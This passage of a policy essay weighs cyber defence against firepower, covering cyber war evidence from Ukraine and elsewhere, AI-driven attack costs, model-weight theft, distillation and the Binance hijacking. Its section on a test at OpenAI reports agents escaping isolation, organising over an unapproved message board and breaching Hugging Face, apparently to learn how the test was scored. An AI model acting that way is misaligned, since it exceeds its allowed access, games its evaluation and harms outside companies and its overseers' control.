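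The formula also assumes that nothing works without cyber defence, which is too pessimistic. Artillery, for example, can still fire if the network is unpatched. If half the force could fight without any cyber defence, the best share for an *a* of 1 would fall from 9.0 to 6.1 per cent. Training troops to fight without their networks is therefore a partial alternative to securing those networks.

Another weakness of the formula is that it counts only the average number of working weapons. Suppose a navy has 100 missiles, and each has a separate 10 per cent chance of failing. On average 90 work, and the chance that fewer than 70 work is below one in a million. Suppose instead that all 100 run the same software, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival can disable it. The average is still 90, but there is a 10 per cent chance that none would work.

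Buying 11 more missiles brings the average back to about 100 in both cases, but it doesn't reduce the one-in-ten chance of disaster, because the new missiles have the same flaw. Removing the flaw would reduce that risk, as would buying some missiles with different software. Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out the risk that several assets fail together. Such risks are likely to be common in AI, because many applications can run on the same few models.

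### Comparing the defender's costs with the attacker's

Missile defence planners in the 1980s used a different measure, the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what an attack costs the attacker with what stopping it costs the defender. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, set conditions for deploying the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned shield against Soviet missiles. One was that it had to be "cost-effective at the margin". Michael Krepon explains in Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze's Strategic Concept* (2010) that this meant an extra increment of missile defence had to cost less than an extra increment of nuclear offence. If it cost more, the Soviet Union could overwhelm the shield by building more missiles, and would have good reason to do so.

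Nitze's test can contradict the marginal rule. Suppose a $50,000 drone is heading for a $2 billion data centre and the only way to stop it is a $1 million interceptor. The defence fails Nitze's test because the interceptor costs 20 times as much as the drone, but the owner should still fire. The test matters when the rival can repeat the attack. For $100 million it could send 2,000 drones, and stopping them all would cost $2 billion, as much as the data centre. The defender therefore needs Nitze's test to judge whether it can afford to keep stopping attacks, even when the marginal rule justifies stopping each one.

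Fixed costs also complicate this comparison. Suppose an attacker spends $2 million on each new way into a network, and the defender can close each one for $200,000, but only after spending $100 million on a monitoring centre. The defence easily passes Nitze's test at the margin, but the defender's total spending exceeds the attacker's until the attacker has paid for the 56th way in.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had a similar worry about the missile shield, whose first stage would have large fixed costs. *Memorandum From William Tobey and Steven Steiner*, written for the national security adviser in early 1987, called the worry legitimate but advised against dropping the test, partly because critics would then say the United States was encouraging the Soviet Union to build more missiles. The presidential directive it quotes had described the test as "much more than an economic argument"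 because the test was meant to discourage an arms race.

Other officials and commentators thought the test was too strict. Fred Iklé, the Pentagon's policy chief, complained in *Memorandum From the Undersecretary of Defense for Policy (Ikle)* that it demanded guarantees in advance against "countermeasures and attacks we have only imagined". The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued in 1985 that costs change as technology and doctrine change. Both objections apply at least as well to AI security, where a new model can change the price of an attack within months, and it isn't clear in which direction. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that the attacker has the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that the defender does.

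Real cost-exchange ratios for cyber attacks are scarce. The best-known attempt is for Stuxnet, the malicious code that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Rebecca Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (International Security, 2017) estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the United States and Israel more than it cost Iran. Most of the attackers' expense was for intelligence, because they had to learn how the centrifuges worked as well as how to get into the computers. Slayton warns against relying on costs alone, since both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at far more than either spent.

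A critic writing for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. That seems fair, because sabotaging a machine requires knowledge that copying a file does not. The ratio for Stuxnet is therefore a poor guide to the theft of model weights. Slayton would probably agree, since she argues that analysts can assess the balance only for a specific operation between specific opponents.

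### When money can't buy the people

Slayton and the ISSF critic both treat skilled labour as decisive, and Slayton finds that it dominates costs on both sides. This makes comparisons in dollars difficult when specialists are scarce.

Planners should compare projects by how much loss each prevents per unit of whatever is in shortest supply, which for cyber defence is often specialists. Suppose two projects cost $30 million each. Securing an AI laboratory prevents $300 million of expected loss and needs 60 specialists, while securing a missile's software prevents $200 million and needs 20. The laboratory project prevents more loss per dollar. But if the country has money to spare and only 60 free specialists, it would do better to secure three such missile systems, which would prevent $600 million of loss for $90 million.

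A staff shortage can also raise spending while making security worse, so a company's security budget can be a misleading measure of its safety. In the earlier example of an AI company with $10 billion at stake, if competition for staff doubled salaries, each dollar would buy half as much protection. The company's best level of spending would rise from $0.62 billion to $0.72 billion, but the rival's chance of success would also rise, from 9 to 12 per cent.

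Technology may ease the shortage of skilled staff. In *'We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,' Pentagon CIO says* (Graham, 2026), Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, argues for using technology to get more from the skilled staff it has. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the US Army has "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team made of AI agents, including network analysts. If such teams work, money spent on computing power could replace some scarce labour.

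An Army official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) warned, however, that vulnerable agents would enlarge the attack surface and leave the Army exposed. In terms of the models, an agent can lower the chance that each attack succeeds but also give the rival another target.

### What auditors can measure

All of these models need an estimate of how much security a given sum buys, and government auditors have found very little evidence on that. *Cybersecurity* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Biden administration's national cyber strategy and its implementation plan lacked outcome measures. It also found that the plan did not include the costs of its initiatives. Staff of the National Cyber Director, who leads the policy, replied that outcome measures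 and cost estimates were both unrealistic at that point. According to CyberScoop, they explained that outcome measures do not yet exist in the wider cybersecurity field.

GAO disagreed. It pointed out that the Treasury already collects figures on ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The reported total for 2021 was about $886 million. The Director's office later accepted the recommendation on outcomes but not the one on costs, and both were still open in August 2025.

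GAO is right that such figures are better than nothing, but they don't measure the loss that spending prevented, which the marginal rule requires. If ransomware losses fall by $100 million, the cause could be better defences, or criminals could have switched to attacking hospitals in another country. An unnoticed theft of model weights would not appear in the figures.

Measurement is at least as hard for AI. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) reports that no widely accepted criteria exist for assessing what generative AI can do in cyber attack or defence. Its suggestions for policymakers include checking whether AI security products provide enough value and expanding the environments for testing them.

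Armed forces could get some of the data they need from exercises. They could have a friendly team of hackers attack the networks of some units but not others, then compare how many missions each group completes. Repeating this with different levels of protection would give a rough estimate of *a*, which the best cyber share depends on. The hackers would have to be about as skilled as a real rival's, and such people are scarce.

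## How much has cyber attack decided in war, and has AI changed that?

Planners can also learn from real wars how much a force depends on its cyber defences. In several wars since 2011, hundreds or thousands of cyber attacks seem to have made little difference to the ordinary fighting. That record may be a poor guide to the next war, because a rival could be saving its best access to enemy networks for a bigger conflict. AI has also made attacks much cheaper since researchers gathered most of the evidence.

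### Why sceptics expected little

Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) accepts that hackers could black out a city or disable a military network. But engineers can usually restore service fairly quickly, so the attacker gains only a period of confusion, which is useful if troops are ready to exploit it. Gartzke compares cyberattacks to First World War artillery barrages, which cleared enemy trenches but achieved no breakthrough unless infantry followed.

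Cyber attack also makes a poor threat. When the United States revealed its stealth aircraft in the 1990s, rivals had no quick way to counter them. But a state that proves it can switch off a rival's phone network helps the rival find and fix the flaw. Gartzke calls such weapons "use and lose" capabilities. On this view, cyber attack mainly helps states that already have strong conventional forces.

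The argument applies to disruption, which a power company can reverse by restarting its grid, but not to theft, because an AI company can't take back a stolen copy of its model weights.

Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) offers an explanation for why the disruption itself tends to disappoint. Hackers work secretly inside systems that someone else built and can change. They want speed (a short time between starting an operation and seeing its effect), intensity (severe damage or many victims) and control over what their code does. To gain more of one, they usually have to give up some of the others. Maschmeyer illustrates this with two 2017 attacks by Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence.

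| | NotPetya (June 2017) | BadRabbit (October 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Development time | 6 months | 12 months |
| How it spread | Automatically | Only when users installed it |
| Reach | About 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone | About 200 targets in four countries |
| Damage | Permanent loss of data | Reversible |

NotPetya cut Ukraine's economic output by about 0.5 per cent in 2017, which is a lot for one operation. But it also spread to 65 countries, hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft and brought US sanctions on Russia. Ukraine kept its pro-European course. The hackers spent twice as long on BadRabbit and added controls, but it achieved almost nothing. About 65 per cent of its victims were in Russia, so it is a questionable example of better control.

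Healey (2022) objects that the theory, which holds that cyber operations are of limited use, leaves out several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replies that these operations become less effective as the attacker's goal becomes more important and urgent, which limits their value in war. An article in War on the Rocks accepts the trade-off but blames much of the slowness on organisation. It argues that US Cyber Command inherited the patient habits of an intelligence agency, and so takes weeks or months over operations that could help within hours. If this is right, a better-organised force could get more out of cyber attack than anyone has so far.

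### Did cyber attacks change the fighting in Ukraine and Syria?

Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov's *Invisible Digital Front* (2017) was the first statistical study of this question. It covers 1,841 cyber attacks and 26,289 violent events from the war between Ukraine's government and Russian-backed rebels, up to February 2016, all reported by more than one source. Most of the cyber attacks were simple, such as flooding a website with traffic until it stopped working.

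For each day they counted government violence, rebel violence, pro-government cyber attacks and pro-rebel cyber attacks. They then estimated how well the recent history of all four counts predicted each one, allowing for holidays, elections and ceasefires. In the days after a surge of cyber attacks, the enemy's violence should have fallen if the attacks forced the enemy to hold back, and risen if they provoked it.

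Neither happened reliably. Violence by one side did predict violence by the other. After a surge in rebel attacks, for example, government operations rose and peaked about two days later. By the thirtieth day of the forecast, rebel violence accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in government violence, and government violence for 12 per cent of the variation in rebel violence. Cyber attacks never accounted for more than about 2 per cent of the variation in either side's violence. The two groups of hackers didn't seem to respond to each other either. Data from Syria's civil war, covering 682 cyber attacks and 9,282 acts of violence, gave a similar result.

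This is good evidence that nuisance attacks don't change the course of fighting, but weaker evidence about a major power's best operations. Kostyuk and Zhukov left out long-running spying campaigns because their intensity did not vary from day to day. They also measured how much violence each side committed rather than who was winning, so they would have missed an operation that helped one side win a battle without changing the number of clashes. Some of the experts they interviewed thought Russia had held back because it already had access to Ukrainian networks and did not want to lose a source of intelligence.

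### What the Viasat attack achieved

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a better test, because Russian government hackers had time to prepare. About an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, Russian military intelligence attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the US company Viasat. According to The Record's *Viasat hack was two incidents and resulted in sanctions*, US and European officials believe the aim was to make it harder for Ukraine's government and military to communicate.

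The attack did work as sabotage. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that the attack hit most of the active modems in Ukraine on one consumer part of the network, and tens of thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe. Operators in Germany lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept working. Viasat stabilised the network within days, but had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems by the end of March.

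The military effect is much less clear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, told reporters in early March 2022 that there had been a "really huge loss in communications", and most people assumed he meant military communications. In Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, Zhora later explained that the armed forces relied mainly on landlines and used the satellite service as a backup, so commanders could coordinate without it. EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, also rates the effect on the military and police as limited.

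Critics of Zhora's account pointed out that landlines do not reach soldiers at the front. Once Russia had jammed their radios, a satellite link might have been the only secure option left. But someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zero Day that the military had too few Viasat terminals for their loss to have a huge effect. Jon Bateman's *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that the attack may have disrupted front-line communications but nobody has confirmed it.

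The effect of the jamming is easier to judge. Jamming is an old form of electronic warfare that drowns out radio signals without breaking into any computer, and Bateman credits it with giving Russian forces an edge in the battle for Kyiv. One Ukrainian brigade commander told the Washington Post that communications were "completely paralyzed". The war's most famous cyber attack may or may not have had a similar effect.

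Russia's destructive cyber attacks fell in number and impact within the first several weeks of the war. Russia often aimed cyber attacks and missiles at the same kinds of target, such as electricity and transport, and Bateman estimates that physical weapons did at least a hundred times as much damage to almost all of them. Russian hackers probably spent more of their effort on spying, but this too seems to have helped the army very little. Russian artillery, for instance, found its targets mainly with drones.

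Bateman's study covers only about the first nine months of the invasion, and the attacks have continued since. Ukraine's security service says it has stopped more than 14,000 large cyber attacks since the invasion began, including over 3,000 in 2025, or about eight a day, RBC-Ukraine reports. The agency has an interest in publishing a high figure, and the count doesn't measure how much harm the attacks would have done.

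Experts still disagreed about the evidence more than a year and a half into the war in Ukraine, according to CNA (2023), a US research organisation. Some of the disagreement is about the standards for judging cyber operations. Two NATO intelligence officials argued in April 2022 that these operations had been Russia's biggest military success so far, but that may reflect how badly the rest of the invasion was going. The officials also accepted that no single kind of operation decides a war.

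### US operations in Venezuela and Iran

US officials have been more positive about their own cyber operations. After American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed Cyber Command among the commands that supported them. After the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Caine said Cyber Command and Space Command had helped clear a path for the force. President Trump suggested that American expertise had turned off most of the lights in Caracas. When the wider war with Iran began in 2026, Caine said the same two commands had acted first, to disrupt Iran's ability to see and communicate.

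All of this fits Gartzke's argument fairly well, because armed forces were ready to use each moment of confusion. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022), which Gartzke wrote with Kostyuk, gives the example of disrupting early-warning radar so that forces can approach unseen. Bateman had already noted that the United States and Israel used cyber operations to help strike high-value targets, and that even the best militaries seem to do this best in narrow, carefully planned operations.

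It is hard to tell how much the hacking contributed, because officials have given few details and the same operations also used bombs and jamming. *New Details On How Space Force Has Waged Electronic Warfare Against Iran* (Trevithick, 2026) covers electronic warfare, which officials often group with cyber attack as "non-kinetic". Officials may also want to promote hacking. *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that they previewed a strategy that emphasises offensive operations and AI. Success against Venezuela or Iran also would not show that the same methods would work against China.

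Cyber conflict can also continue after a ceasefire. In *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say* (DiMolfetta, 2026), one official described cyber operations as "definitely part of warfare that keeps going". A country therefore has to keep paying its network defenders even when it can stop firing interceptors.

### Why a war with China could be different

In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the FBI warned that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. Some of the victims were in Guam, a Pacific island with military bases that US forces would probably use in a war over Taiwan. In some cases the hackers had kept their access for at least five years.

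The agencies said the choice of targets didn't look like ordinary spying. They concluded that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt essential services during a major crisis or war. China denies involvement.

Such access does little for China in peacetime, but it could be valuable in the first week of a war if it delayed ships or aircraft on their way to Taiwan. Gartzke's "use and lose" principle implies that a sensible attacker would save it until then. We can therefore infer little from the lack of a major Chinese attack on American infrastructure so far, because we would expect the same restraint whether the access was formidable or nearly useless. Maschmeyer also treats rivalry between nuclear powers such as the United States and China as a possible exception to the sceptical view. If conventional force is too dangerous, a state may accept the high cost and poor control of an intense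 cyber attack.

Waiting is also risky, because defenders may discover the access, as they did with some of Volt Typhoon's, or remove it by accident when they replace old equipment. China would also need many operations to work at about the same time. Bateman notes that China's cyber forces are probably larger than Russia's but have carried out far fewer destructive attacks, so they could launch a bigger opening strike or bungle it through inexperience.

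Past wars may also understate cyber power because Ukraine was unusually well prepared. Hackers had cut off electricity there in 2015 and 2016, and the NotPetya malware followed in 2017. By 2022 Ukraine had spent years improving its defences, and foreign governments and technology companies then gave it unprecedented help. Taiwan is more technologically advanced, but it is an island, so helpers could not bring in equipment overland. Western companies might also have more to lose by siding with it against China.

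Bateman lists Ukraine's defence among the most important reasons for the poor results of Russia's cyber attacks, along with Russia's limited cyber capacity and weak military institutions. With so many obstacles, removing several might still not have made the attacks much more useful. This is a reason to doubt that better hackers would have won Russia the war. But Ukraine's defence was one of the obstacles, so this doesn't show that Ukraine could have spent less on it.

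### How AI has changed the cost of attack

Nearly all the evidence from Ukraine predates AI agents that can carry out an attack. In November 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed that hackers had used its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls this a qualitative change, because the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work and people made only a few of the decisions.

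If human labour were the only limit, a team that handed that much of its work to the model could attack five to ten times as many targets. The real gain must have been smaller, because the hackers had to check the model's results, some of which were exaggerated or invented. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

Models have improved quickly since then. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on tests in which models attacked a realistic simulation of a company's network. Over 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, though none finished it. A full attempt cost about £65.

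By July the strongest American models were completing a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in six or seven out of ten attempts. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI reported this when they tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which succeeded once in ten attempts. The simulated network was weakly defended, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

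Cheap attempts matter because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt costs £65 and has a 1 per cent chance of success, independent of the others. A hundred attempts would cost £6,500 and give the attacker a 63 per cent chance of getting in at least once. If the defender halved the chance of success for each attempt, the attacker could restore the original odds by spending another £6,500. If the defender instead noticed the attack and shut the attacker out after five attempts, the attacker's chance of getting in would be 5 per cent.

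In this example, quick detection helps far more than modestly better locks. The NCSC found that attacks by current models are noisy and fairly easy to detect, though this may not last. Real attempts are also not independent of one another. If they all rely on the same flaw, fixing it stops them all.

AI can also find the flaws. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a preview of its most advanced model had independently found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI has made it easier to exploit familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software, but does not yet get attackers into well-maintained systems. A break-in they describe later in the article suggests that this understates the threat.

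### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its most capable models. It had reduced their safeguards and believed it had isolated them from the outside world. Agents running on these models found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts other developers' AI models.

In August, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation that found about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unapproved message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

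Woodward and Rogoyski dislike headlines about AI "going rogue" because they think the models did what OpenAI told them to do, and that the real failures were the reduced safeguards and poor isolation. They are right that OpenAI was responsible for both. But METR's findings suggest that the models also did a good deal that nobody had asked for, such as organising hundreds of agents against an outside company.

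The Hugging Face incident was not an act of war, and it involved a company rather than a military target such as an air defence network. It matters militarily mostly because of the amount of labour involved. Bateman estimated that Russia could keep up a militarily useful pace of attacks for weeks at most, and that sustaining one in a major war might take a cyber force many times larger than a country needs in peacetime. A state with enough computing power could run 700 agents, while no state could train 700 skilled hackers in a month.

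Control is likely to be harder. Maschmeyer suggested in 2021 that AI might help hackers control large operations, but a leading AI company could not contain the Hugging Face agents even in a test. A state that released such agents against an enemy's power grid could cause another NotPetya and damage its own companies and allies. That risk might deter a cautious government in peacetime, but probably not one that thought it was losing a war.

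### How AI helps the defence

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers can use them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated defence systems in August 2025. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average.

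Much larger results soon followed outside contests. In April 2026 Mozilla announced that a single new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Each fix protects every user who installs it and destroys the flaw's value to any government that was saving it for a war. Gekker and colleagues' experts saw similar promise in preventing flaws, ranking research on AI that writes more secure code fifth in importance among AI security measures.

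Woodward and Rogoyski warn, however, that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. Mozilla can send an update to millions of browsers within days, but a water company may have to shut down a pumping station to update its controls, and a navy may have to wait until a ship returns to port. AI therefore helps software companies sooner than it helps the operators of old equipment, who include many of Volt Typhoon's likely targets. Those operators would benefit more from staff and spare equipment that let them install repairs without stopping work than from more money for finding flaws.

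### Choosing between cyber defence and firepower

The evidence suggests that firepower is better than cyber attack for destroying things in a long war. Nothing in the war in Ukraine suggests that an army short of shells should spend money on malware instead, and Iran used drones when it damaged data centres in the Gulf in 2026. A modest offensive cyber force can still be worth having for spying, for raids and for the opening hours of a war, when other forces can exploit the confusion.

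Cutting cyber defence for the same reason would be a mistake. Russia's attacks achieved little against a country that had spent years preparing for them, and a less prepared country might do worse. Missiles cannot make up for poor cyber defence if they are waiting to be loaded at a port where an intruder has cut the power. AI strengthens the case for defence because cheap agents could let a rival attack far more ports, railways and power stations at once than its human hackers could.

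Some networks deserve more protection than others, and planners can judge which by asking what an enemy's forces could do while each one was down. If a day without a port's cranes would let an invasion fleet land unopposed, securing the port's network may be worth more than some of the missiles that pass through the port. If staff could work on paper for a week without much harm, a tested backup is probably enough. The backup can be old technology, like the landlines that kept Ukraine's commanders in touch when the satellite network failed.

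## What does a rival gain by stealing or hijacking a country's commercial AI?

The loss from a stolen AI model depends on what the thief can do with it and how soon the thief could have built something as good without stealing. Planners can value a port's network by asking what would happen if it stopped working, but they can't value a stolen model this way because the owner's copy keeps running.

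| What the rival takes | What it gains | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of one model | Chips to run it |
| Methods for building models | Better or cheaper models of its own | Chips, data and engineers to train them |
| A model's answers, for distillation | Some of the model's abilities | A decent model of its own to improve |

A rival can also hijack the AI tools a company uses and turn them against it. Hackers did this in October 2026, when they stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

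### Stealing a model, or the methods behind it

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights gets a working system at once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that the thief can run and adapt the model without further research. The thief can also query it without limit, with no company watching for misuse. The weights reveal some of the methods used to train the model, but not the failed experiments that taught the developers what works. When the owner finishes a better model, the thief has to steal again or fall behind.

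The RAND report is mainly about "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. A rival that had learned the feedback method before its developers published it could have improved every language model it trained afterwards, though it would not have gained a working model.

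Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.8 times a year. If a rival's methods were a year out of date and it stole all the missing ones, it could do with 100,000 chips what used to take it 280,000. This would matter a lot to China, because US export controls limit its supply of advanced chips.

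The theft would still not close a one-year gap. Developers were also using about five times as much computing power each year, so the two trends multiplied effective computing power by about 14 a year. At that pace, a one-time gain of 2.8 times equals about five months of progress. Most thefts would yield much less than a full year of ideas, and a country without enough chips or engineers might be able to do little with the stolen ideas except sell them.

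Methods are harder to contain than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few closely guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. Some are short enough to explain in a casual conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an insight could get out. The 20 experts they consulted thought human spying and weak internal procedures were highly feasible routes for every type of attacker, including the least capable.

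The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means letting each person know only what their job requires. It also stops researchers from learning from each other, so too much could slow the research the company wants to protect. Some insights aren't worth protecting this way, because other developers will discover them within weeks or can infer them from how a product behaves. Secrecy is most worthwhile for methods that are valuable, hard to guess and likely to stay useful for years.

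### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can distill a model without a break-in or a spy. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a common and legitimate way for AI companies to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects that the three companies broke its terms of service and its restrictions on where customers can use Claude.

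Google and OpenAI made similar accusations that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic then accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a later figure of over 151 million exchanges between May and July. More than 120 million of these came after 5 June, unless the later count includes earlier traffic that Anthropic had missed at first. By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

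The 151 million answers would cost about $4.5 million if each contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that AI companies use to measure text) and the price were $15 per million tokens. The length and the price are both guesses, but the total would have to be about 100 times larger to match what analysts think DeepSeek has spent on hardware, which is well over $500 million.

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, when a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies and said they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say it saved them considerable time and money. The companies allegedly copied abilities including software engineering, mathematics and the use of AI agents. They hid where their questions came from by using grey-market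 resellers known as "transfer stations", and their software switched to another route when an American company blocked one.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to "technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Other critics, quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, dispute the word "theft" and point out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Whether a court would call it theft matters little to a defence planner, who needs to know how much distillation helps a rival.

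That is where the evidence is weakest. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and mocked the idea that a frontier model could be trained in 15 days. The timing is good evidence against the claim that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable 5, but developers often add distilled answers late in training, so two weeks could have been enough to improve a nearly finished model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does report one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos class of models.

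The agencies' advisory also says that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the training period they give still ends before either American model was released. Large-scale distillation very probably took place, since three American developers separately reported it. The claim that it is the "core" of Chinese AI development is much less certain, and those developers compete with the companies they accuse.

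Distillation also seems to have failed to transfer some important abilities. Whatever Moonshot took from Claude, K3 was much less reliable at hacking than the best American models in the British and American tests described earlier.

To limit distillation, developers can look for suspicious accounts, such as those behind Alibaba's busiest day, which averaged about 800 exchanges each. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies share information with each other and subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers. Changing answers could harm customers whom a company wrongly suspects, and the agencies say distillers already check for altered answers.

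Rivals can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this as harder to stop than direct attacks, presumably because the questions came from genuine customers. A government could instead punish the companies that use these records, but Martindale reports that China has threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Developers can probably make distillation slower and more expensive, and this is worth doing for their newest models. They are unlikely to end it while they sell access to the public.

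### Turning a company's AI against it

An attacker who hijacks an AI tool gains whatever access the tool has. A customer service agent may be able to issue refunds, and a coding agent may be able to change the software that runs a factory. An attacker could also sabotage a tool without taking it over, perhaps by altering a bank's fraud detector so that it ignores certain transfers. One compromised update to a popular model could affect thousands of businesses at once.

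The theft from Binance began with people rather than AI. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) traces it to June, when an engineer who worked on the exchange's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a developer tool containing malicious code. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the hackers had already learned what the engineer's job was and who else was on the team.

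In September they posed as recruiters for a fake company and approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, they sent the engineer a coding test that contained malware. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance's security software missed the malware.

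On 20 October the hackers used the AI tool and the second engineer's computer to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Binance refers to "compromised internal AI tooling", so the hackers had apparently hijacked the tool rather than just used it as an employee would. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script on the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

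Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* quotes an FBI statement blaming North Korea, which denies the theft. Binance and other platforms froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, leaving the thieves with about $3.5 billion. Greig notes that, according to investigators from the United Nations and several countries, North Korea has spent much of its stolen cryptocurrency on ballistic missiles. Weak security at a private company can therefore help fund weapons that other countries must buy interceptors to stop.

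Insecure AI accounts for only part of the loss. The hijacked tool was one step in a five-month operation, and the hackers, who already controlled an engineer's computer, might have reached the other developers without the tool. If they had a 50% chance of doing so, securing the tool would have cut the expected loss by only half.

The first transfers took almost $400 million and alerted Binance, but staff lost time during the attack working out how to revoke access. If they could have frozen every wallet at the first alert, they might have saved most of the other $5.9 billion. A business that gives an AI tool valuable access should therefore also pay for ordinary controls, such as limits on large transfers and a shutdown procedure that staff have practised.

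North Korea wanted money, so it had good reason to act as soon as it could. A state preparing for war might instead hold its access to a rival's commercial AI in reserve, as the Volt Typhoon hackers seem to have done with their access to American infrastructure.

### How quickly a stolen model loses value

A stolen model is useful only until the thief can build or download one as good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Most of the leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones are closed, so this is also a rough estimate of how far open Chinese models trail closed American ones.

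The hacking tests are a more recent but cruder measure of the gap. No public model had finished the NCSC's simulated attack by March 2026, but K3 had finished a similar one by July. If the two attacks were equally difficult, K3 was only about four months behind the first public American model to finish. But K3 succeeded far less often than the best American models, so it was further behind in reliability. Four to eight months seems a fair estimate of the overall gap in 2026. China's best models may be further behind the ones most worth stealing, because American developers have stronger models they have not released.

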